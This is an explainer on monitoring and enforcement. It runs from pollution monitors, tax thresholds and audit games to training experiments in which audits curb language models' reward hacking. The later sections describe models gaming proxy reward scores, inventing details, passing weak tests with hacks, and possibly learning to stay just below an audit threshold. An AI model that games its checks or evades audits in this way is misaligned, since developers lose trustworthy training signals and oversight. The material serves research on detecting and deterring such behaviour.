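Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so few other causes could produce this pattern. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either near sites that run every day or near more than 800 sites that follow the same calendar but measure pollutants without a legal limit. Near 490 sites that closed, the gap was 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards. Pollution there rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitoring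 days and not just moving it to the next day.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% after months in which a county's particle level had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year and ground-level readings showed the same gap as the satellite's, a county with a recorded average of 14.8 would comply, although its true average would be about 15.7.

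Part of the adjustment came from local governments. Many cities issue public warnings, called Action Days, when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that cities were about 10% more likely to start one on a monitoring day. That difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, so most of the gap must have other causes. Counties with many wood product manufacturers were more likely to have large gaps. These plants run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift work by a day, unlike a coal power station that runs around the clock.

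Random monitoring days would make it much harder to time pollution cuts to the schedule. A county that cuts pollution on the 61 published days improves every reading in its record. If the EPA drew the days secretly, cutting pollution on any 61 days would improve only about ten readings. Zou doubts that secret scheduling would be easy, because staff have to plan the filter work and a list drawn up in January could leak. More frequent monitoring also seems to help. At sites that run every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou did find a gap at such sites when they were far from an everyday monitor. Continuous monitors leave no unwatched days, but at the replacement rate Zou observed, they would not cover the whole network until 2035.

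Air monitors have to stay switched on to record pollution, and they are often run by the same local governments whose air they check. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when a county had issued an air quality alert, a sign that officials expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

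### Spanish firms just below six million euros

Spain's tax agency has a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the agency, and they are better qualified on average. Firms just above and just below the threshold pay the same tax rates, file the same forms and go through the same computer checks.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms cluster just below the threshold to avoid the unit. The figures here come from their 2015 working paper, which covers 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

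Economists call such a cluster bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many firms would have reported each level of revenue if there had been no threshold:

1. Divide revenue into narrow bands and count the firms in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold.
3. Count how many more firms than the curve predicts are just below the threshold, and how many fewer are just above it.
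4. Extend the excluded range above the threshold until the missing firms roughly equal the extra ones. This assumes that firms changed their reports and did not close.
5. Divide the number of extra firms by the height of the curve at the threshold.

The last step converts the number of extra firms below the threshold into an amount of revenue. If the curve predicts 100 firms for every €100,000 of revenue and there are 94 extra firms, those firms would normally have filled the first €94,000 above the threshold. The estimate for Spain was also €94,000, an average reduction of about 1.6% of revenue.

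That average includes firms that did not react. In the first €100,000 above the threshold, where almost any firm would gain by reporting slightly less, about two thirds of the predicted number of firms remained. If only the missing third reacted, their average reduction was about €276,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez treat this as a lower limit. Their upper limit is €520,000, because the missing firms came from as far up as about €6.5 million.

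A firm can stay below the threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. Firms just below it reported spending more on materials and less on wages, relative to revenue, than firms just above it. If they had really sold less, both ratios should have been lower. Some of them probably exaggerated their purchases and paid part of their wages off the books, both of which reduce tax.

Bunching was strongest among firms that sell to other businesses. In metal manufacturing and transport, for example, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 for shops, restaurants and hotels. Business customers report their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare the buyer's report of a sale with the seller's. A restaurant that takes cash leaves less evidence for additional auditors to find, so it has less reason to avoid them, although it may well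 evade more tax.

Firms did not bunch below another threshold, under which small companies paid a tax rate five percentage points lower. They seem to have feared the special unit more than the higher rate. Firms above the €6 million threshold reported taxable profit of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for firms below it. The unit therefore probably improves compliance among the firms it monitors. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez recommend extending it to smaller firms, although firms could still bunch below a lower threshold.

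A gradual increase in monitoring would weaken that incentive. Suppose the audit rate jumps from 2% to 10% at €6 million. A firm with revenue of €6.05 million that hides €50,000 then cuts its audit risk by eight percentage points. If the rate instead rises evenly from 2% at €3 million to 10% at €9 million, hiding the same amount lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a point. An agency can also keep the rule secret, as the IRS does with its risk formula, but the Spanish threshold has to be public so that firms know which office handles their returns.

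### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the plant's water and air. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Under the rules, dishonest auditors could lose their licence, but the state regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

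Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
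- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the other half, which still used the usual system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat readings put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, much as the Spanish firms' revenue bunched below their threshold, but the repeat readings rule out the innocent explanation that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely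 showed compliance.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of the soot readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest people.

Plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of this drop in average pollution is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

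Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have left auditors too poorly paid to take measurements, and with better pay alone, auditors might have kept the extra money and still not taken them. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered, because reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Other changes at that time could have contributed.

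An independently assigned auditor can still gain a reason to please the party it audits. A 2026 conference paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studies Chinese cities where firms the cities did not choose run the pollution monitors. Some cities sign related contracts with their assigned firm, and air pollution drops around the time of signing. The paper's interpretation is that cities are capturing their monitors. If that is correct, a rule about who appoints the monitor also needs to cover the monitor's other business with the city.

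### Why extra random inspections achieved little

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. In a parallel experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had been choosing its usual inspections with some skill. Half of the plants received fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Like the tax inspectors in Senegal, the officials had useful knowledge that random selection ignores. They still had poor information about what each plant emitted, so better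 measurements would help them further.

The regulator's penalties also help explain the weak effect. The regulator reserved the harshest ones, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the owner of a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from a random visit. The 2014 version of the study estimated that an average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra random visits as in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter. In Rajasthan, by contrast, the police could punish any drunk driver they stopped. Extra random checks deter people only if those likely to be checked face a serious penalty when caught.

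### Why larger fines may not reduce violations

Inspectors adapt too, because they prefer to go where they expect to find violations. Economists model this with the inspection game. A firm that violates a rule gains *g* if nobody checks and loses *F* if an inspector catches it. The inspector uses up *c* on each check and gains *v* from each catch. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

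| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm loses *F*, inspector gains *v* − *c* | Firm gains *g*, inspector gets nothing |
| Firm complies | Firm gets nothing, inspector loses *c* | Neither gains or loses |

If *v* is greater than *c*, no fixed pair of choices can last. Firms would violate if the inspector always stayed away, she would then start checking, firms would comply, and she would stop again. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent. Let *q* be the inspection rate. A firm is indifferent when

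(1 − *q*)*g* = *qF*, so *q* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

Let *r* be the violation rate. The inspector is indifferent when her expected gain covers her cost:

*rv* = *c*, so *r* = *c*/*v*.

The fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1, *F* = 9, *c* = 1, *v* = 10 | 10% | 10% |
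| Fine raised to 19 | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of a check cut to 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Value of a catch raised to 20 | 10% | 5% |

A larger fine at first makes firms more careful. The inspector then finds too few violations to justify her trips, so she checks less often, until firms violate as often as before. In this model, the way to reduce violations is to make checking cheaper or to make catching a violation more valuable to the inspector. Auditors under Gujarat's old system had the opposite incentive, because a truthful report of heavy pollution could lose them a client. The accuracy bonus gave them a reason to measure properly.

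The paradox depends on an inspector who cares only about catching violators and can change her mind after every trip. An agency with a fixed inspection schedule doesn't inspect less when violations fall, so the model isn't evidence that fines never work.

### What changes when the inspector can commit

Suppose the inspector announces that she will check 11% of firms, chosen at random, and everyone believes her. With a gain of 1 and a fine of 9, a violation has an expected value of 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10, so every firm that cares only about money complies. The inspector checks one percentage point more firms than in the original game, and the violation rate falls from 10% to zero.

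Larger fines are also useful again. If the agency can check only 7% of firms, a violation has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.63 = +0.30 with a fine of 9, so every firm violates. With a fine of 19, the expected value is 0.93 − 1.33 = −0.40, so none do. Alternatively, an agency that already checks 11% of firms could raise the fine and cut its inspections to just over 5% without losing compliance.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once every firm complies, each visit costs money and finds nothing, so the inspector would prefer not to go, and a finance ministry may question the expense. Firms that expect the visits to stop will start breaking the rules. A budget reserved for random checks or a published count of completed ones would make the promise more believable. Managers who reward inspectors only for violations found push them back toward the original game.

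The same formula may explain why the extra visits in Gujarat did so little. If the penalty only equals the gain from a violation, a plant does better by complying only when the inspection rate exceeds 50%, so doubling a low rate would not be enough.

### When to concentrate checks and announce them

An inspector who commits to a rule must also decide how widely to spread the checks. Suppose drivers on ten roads gain 1 from speeding if they aren't stopped and lose 9 if they are, so only a chance of being stopped above 10% deters them. The police have enough patrols to give every driver a 5% chance of being stopped. If they spread the patrols evenly, everyone speeds. If they put all the patrols on four roads and announce which ones, the chance on those roads rises to 12.5%, and drivers slow down there but speed on the other six. If the police had enough patrols for a 12% chance on every road,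 spreading them evenly would stop speeding on all ten.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear argued that telling pupils which topics an exam will cover is like telling drivers where the police are. Pupils who find studying hard may learn the announced topics but give up if they have to prepare for everything, while those who find it easy learn more if the topics stay secret.

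Real drivers differ in how much risk they will accept. Let *s*(*q*) be the share who obey the limit when the chance of being stopped is *q*. With two equally busy roads and enough patrols for a 5% chance on each, concentrating all of them on one road is better if

*s*(10%) + *s*(0) > 2 × *s*(5%).

This holds when the second five percentage points persuade more drivers than the first five. Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd built on this idea in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) and applied it to speed checks that Belgian police announced in advance. The police can pick the roads for a crackdown at random, even if all the roads are alike, and then publicise the choice.

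An announced crackdown works badly if people can easily move the violation somewhere else, as drivers in Rajasthan could when the police kept their checkpoints in one place. With its calendar, the EPA also concentrates its checks on announced days, and factories can shift work by a day. Lazear's argument would support the calendar only if the EPA cared mainly about the air on those days, but it wants to know about the whole year.

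Announcing an order of checks can help when violators would otherwise overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose 100 people could each make a false claim for a grant, again with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, and the agency can audit five claims. If all 100 people claim and the agency picks five at random, each faces a 5% chance of an audit, so a false claim is worth the risk. If only one person claims, that person is certain to be audited. Whether people cheat therefore depends on what they expect others to do, and the agency may end up with 100 false claims.

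It could instead publish a list of all 100 names and promise to audit the first five claimants on it. The first five people know that they will be audited if they claim, so they don't claim. The next five can work this out and see that they would then be audited if they claimed, so they don't claim either, and so on down the list. Five audits can then deter all 100 people. This works only if everyone trusts the agency and expects the others to reason correctly. Honest claims would also use up audits, so the agency would need a larger budget if many people were entitled to the grant.

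### When detection outruns review

Software can make detection much cheaper, but people often still have to decide what to do with each case it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that chooses how much to invest in detection and a firm that can redesign its conduct after a penalty. The redesigned conduct is still harmful, but the regulator has to detect it again. For example, an online shop fined for disguising a subscription as a free trial might change the wording and carry on.

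Because penalties are capped, the model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator first catches it, or keeps redesigning after every penalty. Better detection can move a firm from constant redesign to stopping after the first catch, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator catches more versions of the same conduct and has more cases to process, but total harm may not fall. If the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply, the regulator has to invest even more.

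False alarms add to the workload. Suppose software screens 100,000 cases, 100 of them violations, and staff have time to review 500 of the flagged cases, chosen at random.

| Violations the software flags | Sound cases it flags | Total flagged | Violations that staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 22 |
| 99% | 2% | 2,097 | 24 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 41 |

Catching nearly all the violations helps staff find only two more, while halving the false alarms helps them find 19 more. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that when review capacity is short, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Their result is theoretical, and they have not tested it on a real regulator. Work can easily outgrow staff even without new software, as it did at the Spanish tax unit. Between 1995 and 2007, the number of firms above the unit's threshold rose from 11,107 to 34,923, mainly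 because the economy grew in money terms, while its staffing stagnated.

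## Frequent small fines or rare large ones: an audit experiment on a language model

Developers can test on a language model whether rare large fines deter as well as frequent small ones. A tax agency can hardly run that test on people, because it would have to fine some of them ten times as heavily as others for the same offence. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put random audits into the training of a small model, then raised the audit probability while cutting the fine in proportion. Frequent audits with small fines led to better answers than rare audits with large ones, but probably for reasons that have little to do with why people fear getting caught.

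### A proxy score and a true score

The audit experiment used a model from the open Qwen family with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues first taught it to follow instructions using example conversations. They then trained it by reward for 600 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and a reward model scored all 512. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limited how much this training could change it.

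The reward model, which Wang and colleagues call the proxy, was another small Qwen model. It was trained on 3,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, preferred. On new pairs, it was right about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat the average score of the two larger models as the truth, so the proxy is the weak check here and the larger pair is the strong one. Both scores are in standard deviations from the starting models' average, so one can be subtracted from the other.

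In economics, rent-seeking means getting income by exploiting the rules instead of producing something useful. Wang and colleagues define the rent on an answer as its proxy score minus its true score. In one run without audits, the true score stopped rising after about 370 steps while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training without audits, 41% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in true score, a share the researchers call the capture index.

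When Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from the final answers, 35% of the added rent disappeared. The training by reward also made the model more likely to invent details when asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. It did so 97% of the time, up from 83% before the training. The proxy couldn't check facts, and it scored confident details higher than admissions of ignorance. When the same starting model was trained against a proxy built on Llama, another model family, it instead left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues asked these questions only of models trained without audits, so it isn't known whether audits would have reduced the inventions.

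### What an audited answer earns

Let *S* be an answer's proxy score and *Q* its true score, so that its rent is *S* − *Q*. Without an audit, the answer earns *S*. With one, it earns

*R* = *Q* − *F* × max(0, *S* − *Q* − *τ*).

Here *τ* is a tolerance, set so that 90% of the starting models' answers had rent below it, and *F* is the fine for each unit of rent above *τ*. An audit takes back the unearned score, as a tax examiner collects unpaid tax, and adds a fine if the rent exceeds *τ*.

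Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a true score of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.7 (all three numbers are invented). Its rent is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is 0.5 above the tolerance. The table shows the calculation for this answer under each of the three combinations of audit probability and fine that Wang and colleagues compared.

| Audit probability *p* | Fine *F* | Reward if audited | Average fine | Average reward |
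|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.8 − 25 = −24.2 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.8 − 10 = −9.2 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7 | 0.5 | 1.26 |

The average fine is the same in every row because *p* × *F* is always 1. All three combinations would deter equally under Becker's model of crime.

An expected fine of 1 is just high enough that extra rent lowers the model's average reward. If the model makes an answer look better by 1 without improving it, its reward rises by 1 if there is no audit and falls by *F* if there is one. With audit probability *p*, the average change in reward is (1 − *p*) − *pF*, which is −*p* when *pF* = 1. With an expected fine of 0.1 or 0.3, extra rent would still raise the average reward at any of these audit probabilities. In short pilot runs, those smaller fines closed 17% and 20% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on true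 scores alone, while an expected fine of 1 closed 44%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a similar condition for a different kind of correction. Auditing some answers reduces the errors that a flawed automatic check accepts, provided the correction outweighs the incentive from that check's reward.

### Two, five and twenty per cent

Audits feed the true score into training, so the model could learn to exploit the quirks of that score too. Wang and colleagues therefore had two Gemma 4 models, from a family unrelated to the other models in the experiment, compare the final model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The Gemma models judged each pair in both orders. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they preferred the final model. Each row averages three training runs, except the last, which averages two.

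| Condition | Share of answers audited | Fine *F* | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Middle | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| True score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

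Across the three rows with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a slope clearly above zero as evidence that certainty matters more than severity, and an interval within three points of zero as consistent with Becker's prediction. The slope was nearly the same for each judge alone.

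Rare severe audits beat no audits by only 0.6 points. The fines limited gaming and halved the capture index, but the index fell mainly because the model's proxy score rose less. The true score hardly changed, so the answers were not much better.

Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added half a point. The three runs at 5% varied much more than the runs at 2% or 20%, so the 5% result is the least reliable. The results are better evidence against very rare audits than for making audits as frequent as possible.

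Two common remedies that need no audits did worse than doing nothing. A penalty on long answers gave a win rate of 60.4%, and scoring each answer by the lower of two proxies gave 61.4%.

### The fine or the extra truth?

More frequent audits also put more true scores into training, which could improve the answers even without deterrence. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of answers and replacing their scores with the true ones, without adding a fine. The win rate rose by 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points when there was also a fine. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

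That is reasonable for audits at 5%, but they ran no such check at 20%, where four times as many answers get their true score. The formula also shows that the three conditions put unequal pressure on the model, because only the expected fine was equal, not the whole expected loss. Each extra unit of rent above the tolerance adds 0.02 to the expected loss under the rare audits and 0.20 under the frequent ones. If this were the main reason for the result, though, the win rate should have risen most between 5% and 20%, where it rose least.

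### A rare large fine makes training noisy

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. Their procedure compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight have the scores in the example above, and only one is audited, with *F* = 50. Its reward is −24.2 while the others get 2.0, so it is 26.2 below their average. Each of the other seven is 3.7 above the average it is compared with. Training then pushes the model hard away from one answer and towards seven that are just as bad. With *F* = 5, the audited answer would be 3.7 below its comparison average and the others only 0.5 above theirs.

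Such accidents would even out over enough audits, but large fines are rare by design. With a 2% audit probability, about ten of the 512 answers in a step get an audit, and at the start of training only about one of those ten has enough rent for a fine. The standard deviation of the fine on a given answer, divided by its average, is

√((1 − *p*)/*p*),

which is 7.0 at 2%, 4.4 at 5% and 2.0 at 20%. In the actual runs, the furthest that any answer fell below its comparison group was 28.7 with rare audits, 7.5 with frequent ones and 1.3 with none.

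Li and colleagues proved that when training compares rewards with a group average and doesn't rescale them, as in this experiment, the average update depends only on each answer's audit probability multiplied by the correction it would receive. The fines in the three conditions therefore push the model in the same direction with the same average strength. The conditions still differ in noise and in the share of true scores, which is greater at 20%. The theorem covers only the raw update, and the software that applies updates may treat a few extreme ones differently from many small ones.

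Li and colleagues also found that noise can reduce accuracy. On arithmetic puzzles, they tried a correction based on random audits that matches a full audit on average. It left the model 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate on new problems than a less random rule did with the same audit budget. Auditing everything gave results within about two points of that rule, so the average update did not cause the loss. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, although the task and the training method were different. A more direct test would keep the audit probability at 2% and use many more answers per step, which would reduce the noise without changing the fine.

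### People fear certainty for other reasons

The result resembles the finding from crime research that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but people have reasons to respond this way that a model in training lacks. One explanation in Nagin's *Deterrence* is that an arrest brings censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, however light the sentence. *Who is Afraid of the Stick?* (Engel and Nagin, 2015) also lists stigma, along with a taste for risk and a focus on the present.

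A small language model has no reputation to lose, and it is trained to maximize average reward. If every update reflected the true average, training would make the model risk-neutral, as in the simplest version of Becker's model, but the updates are noisy. A tax agency can't conclude from this experiment that taxpayers will respond to frequent audits, and a developer can't rely on studies of burglars to predict a model's behavior.

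The evidence on people is also mixed. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 students choose repeatedly between paying to comply with a rule and risking a fine. With the expected fine held constant, larger fines deterred them more than a higher chance of detection did. Becker's model predicts this for people who dislike risk, as 83% of the students did. An earlier experiment she describes found the same among students and the opposite among prisoners.

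### Random and targeted audits

In the targeted condition, a second proxy built on Llama also scored each answer. Wang and colleagues audited every answer that the Qwen proxy scored higher than the Llama proxy by more than a fixed threshold, and no others, reasoning that a large gap suggests rent. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting models' answers.

The rule started out auditing 5% of answers but ended up auditing 8.2%, because the two proxies disagreed more often as the model changed. The Spanish tax unit had a similar problem when economic growth carried more firms over its fixed threshold. Random auditing checked the same share of answers at the end of training as at the beginning.

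Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial scheme. Per thousand audits, they added 0.26 points to the win rate, and random audits at 5% added 0.28, so Wang and colleagues call the two equally efficient. But the comparison favors random audits, because targeted audits covered 8.2% of answers and the returns from random audits fall quickly as coverage rises. At 20%, a thousand random audits added only 0.08 points. The results at 5% and 20% suggest that random audits covering 8.2% of answers would have produced a win rate of about 71%, two points below the targeted scheme. That difference could easily be chance, since even the measured lead of targeted audits over random ones at 5% has an interval from −1.0 to 5.3 points. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which method is better. The clearer advantage of random audits is that a developer knows beforehand how many there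 will be.

Targeting also required a second proxy to score every answer. This took little compute here, since the proxies were much smaller than the models that supplied the true score.

### Did the model learn to stay below the threshold?

A model can learn to stay below a fixed threshold without seeing the threshold or the second proxy's score. Answers just below the threshold keep their full proxy score, while similar answers just above it may lose theirs, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If this happens often enough, answers should bunch just below the threshold, as Spanish firms did below six million euros.

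Wang and colleagues looked for this with a version of the same test. They sorted the training answers after step 100 by how much the two proxies disagreed. A narrow window just below the threshold held 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve predicted (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%). As a placebo, they applied the test to a run with random audits, where crossing the threshold had no consequences, and found an excess of 0.1%.

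The difference between the two is 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6. The interval includes zero, and Wang and colleagues call the result only a first sign. The effect is also small in practice. The rule audited more answers as training went on, so the model didn't escape the audits on a large scale.

### How far the result can be trusted

All the audit runs used one model and one proxy, and most conditions had three runs. The language models and proxies in the project had between one and two billion parameters. Wang and colleagues leave tests on larger models to labs with more computing power. A more capable model might find the threshold faster, or discover kinds of rent that a small one can't produce.

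Two reward models produced the true score, and the proxy had learned from the same models' preferences. Measured against that score, an audit in this experiment could never be wrong, whereas human inspectors miss a good share of faults. No human expert rated the answers. The Gemma judges agreed with the true score on about 86% of test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from another developer, agreed with it on 87% of the pairs where it reached a decision. Models may still share blind spots that a person would notice.

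The judges' preferences also conflicted with the true score in some of the most important conditions. Targeted audits left the true score at 1.67, the same as without audits, but the judges clearly preferred the resulting answers. Although taking the lower of two proxies raised the true score to 1.78, the judges liked those answers less than the ones from training without audits. Frequent random audits reached a true score of 1.90, well above targeted audits, but the judges put targeted audits slightly ahead.

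Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment or published a reply to it yet. A repeat would need fairly little computing time by the standards of the field, since the audit runs took about 510 hours on A100 graphics processors. Human ratings of the final answers would probably add more than further runs with the same judges.

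## Which outputs to check and how to correct them: a second training experiment

Wang and colleagues couldn't show that targeted audits work better than random ones, but Li and colleagues found much clearer evidence that they do. They trained models on tasks where the weak check was an easy-to-run pass-or-fail test. A hack was an answer that passed this test without solving the task. When they audited a random third of the passing answers, hacks still made up between a third and just over half of all answers. A targeted rule with the same budget almost eliminated hacks and ended up using half as many audits.

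### How training compares answers

Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of training language models by reward. Like Wang and colleagues' procedure, GRPO makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the average reward for this group of answers from each reward, and the standard version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A high reward therefore has no effect on training if every other answer in the group earned the same reward.

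In the programming tasks, a passing answer earned a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a hard problem, and four are hacks and twelve are failures. If an audit catches all four hacks, the developer has to decide what reward to give them instead.

| Reward for each hack | Group average | Hacks, compared with the average | Failures, compared with the average |
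|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Without an audit, training strengthens the hacks. If the caught hacks earn the same as ordinary failures, all 16 rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from it. This is like collecting unpaid tax without adding a fine. Training no longer strengthens the hacks in the audited group, but it still does in every group that nobody audits.

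The reflected penalty is 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* the reward for failing. It is as far below *b* as *a* is above it, so it discourages the hacks exactly as strongly as training would have encouraged them. It also slightly reinforces the twelve failures, although none of them solved the problem, because GRPO only compares answers within a group.

Partly reducing a caught hack's reward achieves even less than giving it the ordinary failure reward. If a caught hack earned 2.0, its reward would still be 1.125 above the average. That is half the original difference, but the standard deviation would also halve, so dividing by it would leave the push toward the hack as strong as before.

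The penalty for caught hacks made a large difference in training. In one pair of runs, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at every step. Over the last ten steps, hacks made up 46% of answers when caught hacks earned the failure reward and 0.04% when they got the reflected penalty. Even when every passing answer was audited, the failure reward still left 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% hacks in three runs, while the reflected penalty left none.

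### Where an audit changes the most

Suppose *k* of the *K* answers in a group pass and the others all earn the failure reward. After the division by the standard deviation, the push on each passing answer is

√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*)/(*Kk*)).

| Passing answers out of 16 | Push on each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

A hack gets the strongest push from training when hardly any other answer passes. A developer with twelve audits could check three groups of four hacks each or one group of twelve. With the reflected penalty, the audits would change the push on each hack by 3.35 in the small groups and by 1.12 in the large one.

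Li and colleagues' targeted rule therefore audits every passing answer in the group with the fewest, then moves to the group with the next fewest, until the budget runs out. If four audits are left and the next group has eight passing answers, it audits all eight with a probability of one half. They proved that this removes the most push from hacks among rules that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is never worth more in a group with more passes. That could be false if, for example, the few answers that pass on hard problems are mostly genuine.

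The weak check already provides the number of passes, but this number doesn't identify the hacks. Moya and colleagues proved that no method can use the weak check's record alone to reliably tell which accepted answers are wrong, however long training runs. Unlike a tax agency's risk score, which predicts where the errors are, the number of passes shows only where a hack would gain most. In this experiment, the low-pass groups also happened to contain more hacks. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted audits caught one, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in randomly chosen groups.

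### Results in two environments

Li and colleagues used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in LeetCode, the programming environment, and one with 3 billion parameters in Countdown-Code, which sets arithmetic puzzles. In Countdown-Code, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. The researchers first trained both models without audits until about a quarter of the models' answers were hacks. They then continued training for 40 steps under each rule, with an audit budget of 33% of passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. All the audits in the table used the reflected penalty.

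| Environment and rule | Runs | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, fewest passes first | 3 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| LeetCode, random groups | 3 | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| LeetCode, random single answers | 3 | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| LeetCode, no audits | 1 | 53% | 0 |
| Countdown-Code, fewest passes first | 3 | Below 1% | 1,393–1,403 |
| Countdown-Code, random groups | 1 | 50% | 2,368 |

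The targeted rule used fewer audits because the budget was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the hacks were gone.

The models behaved the same way on new problems. In LeetCode, 49% to 62% of answers were hacks after training with random group audits, and at most 0.3% were after training with targeted audits. But targeted audits did not detectably increase the share of LeetCode problems the model solved, so they mainly replaced hacks with ordinary failures. In Countdown-Code, the model trained with targeted audits solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than the one trained with random group audits.

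### Why the random audits failed

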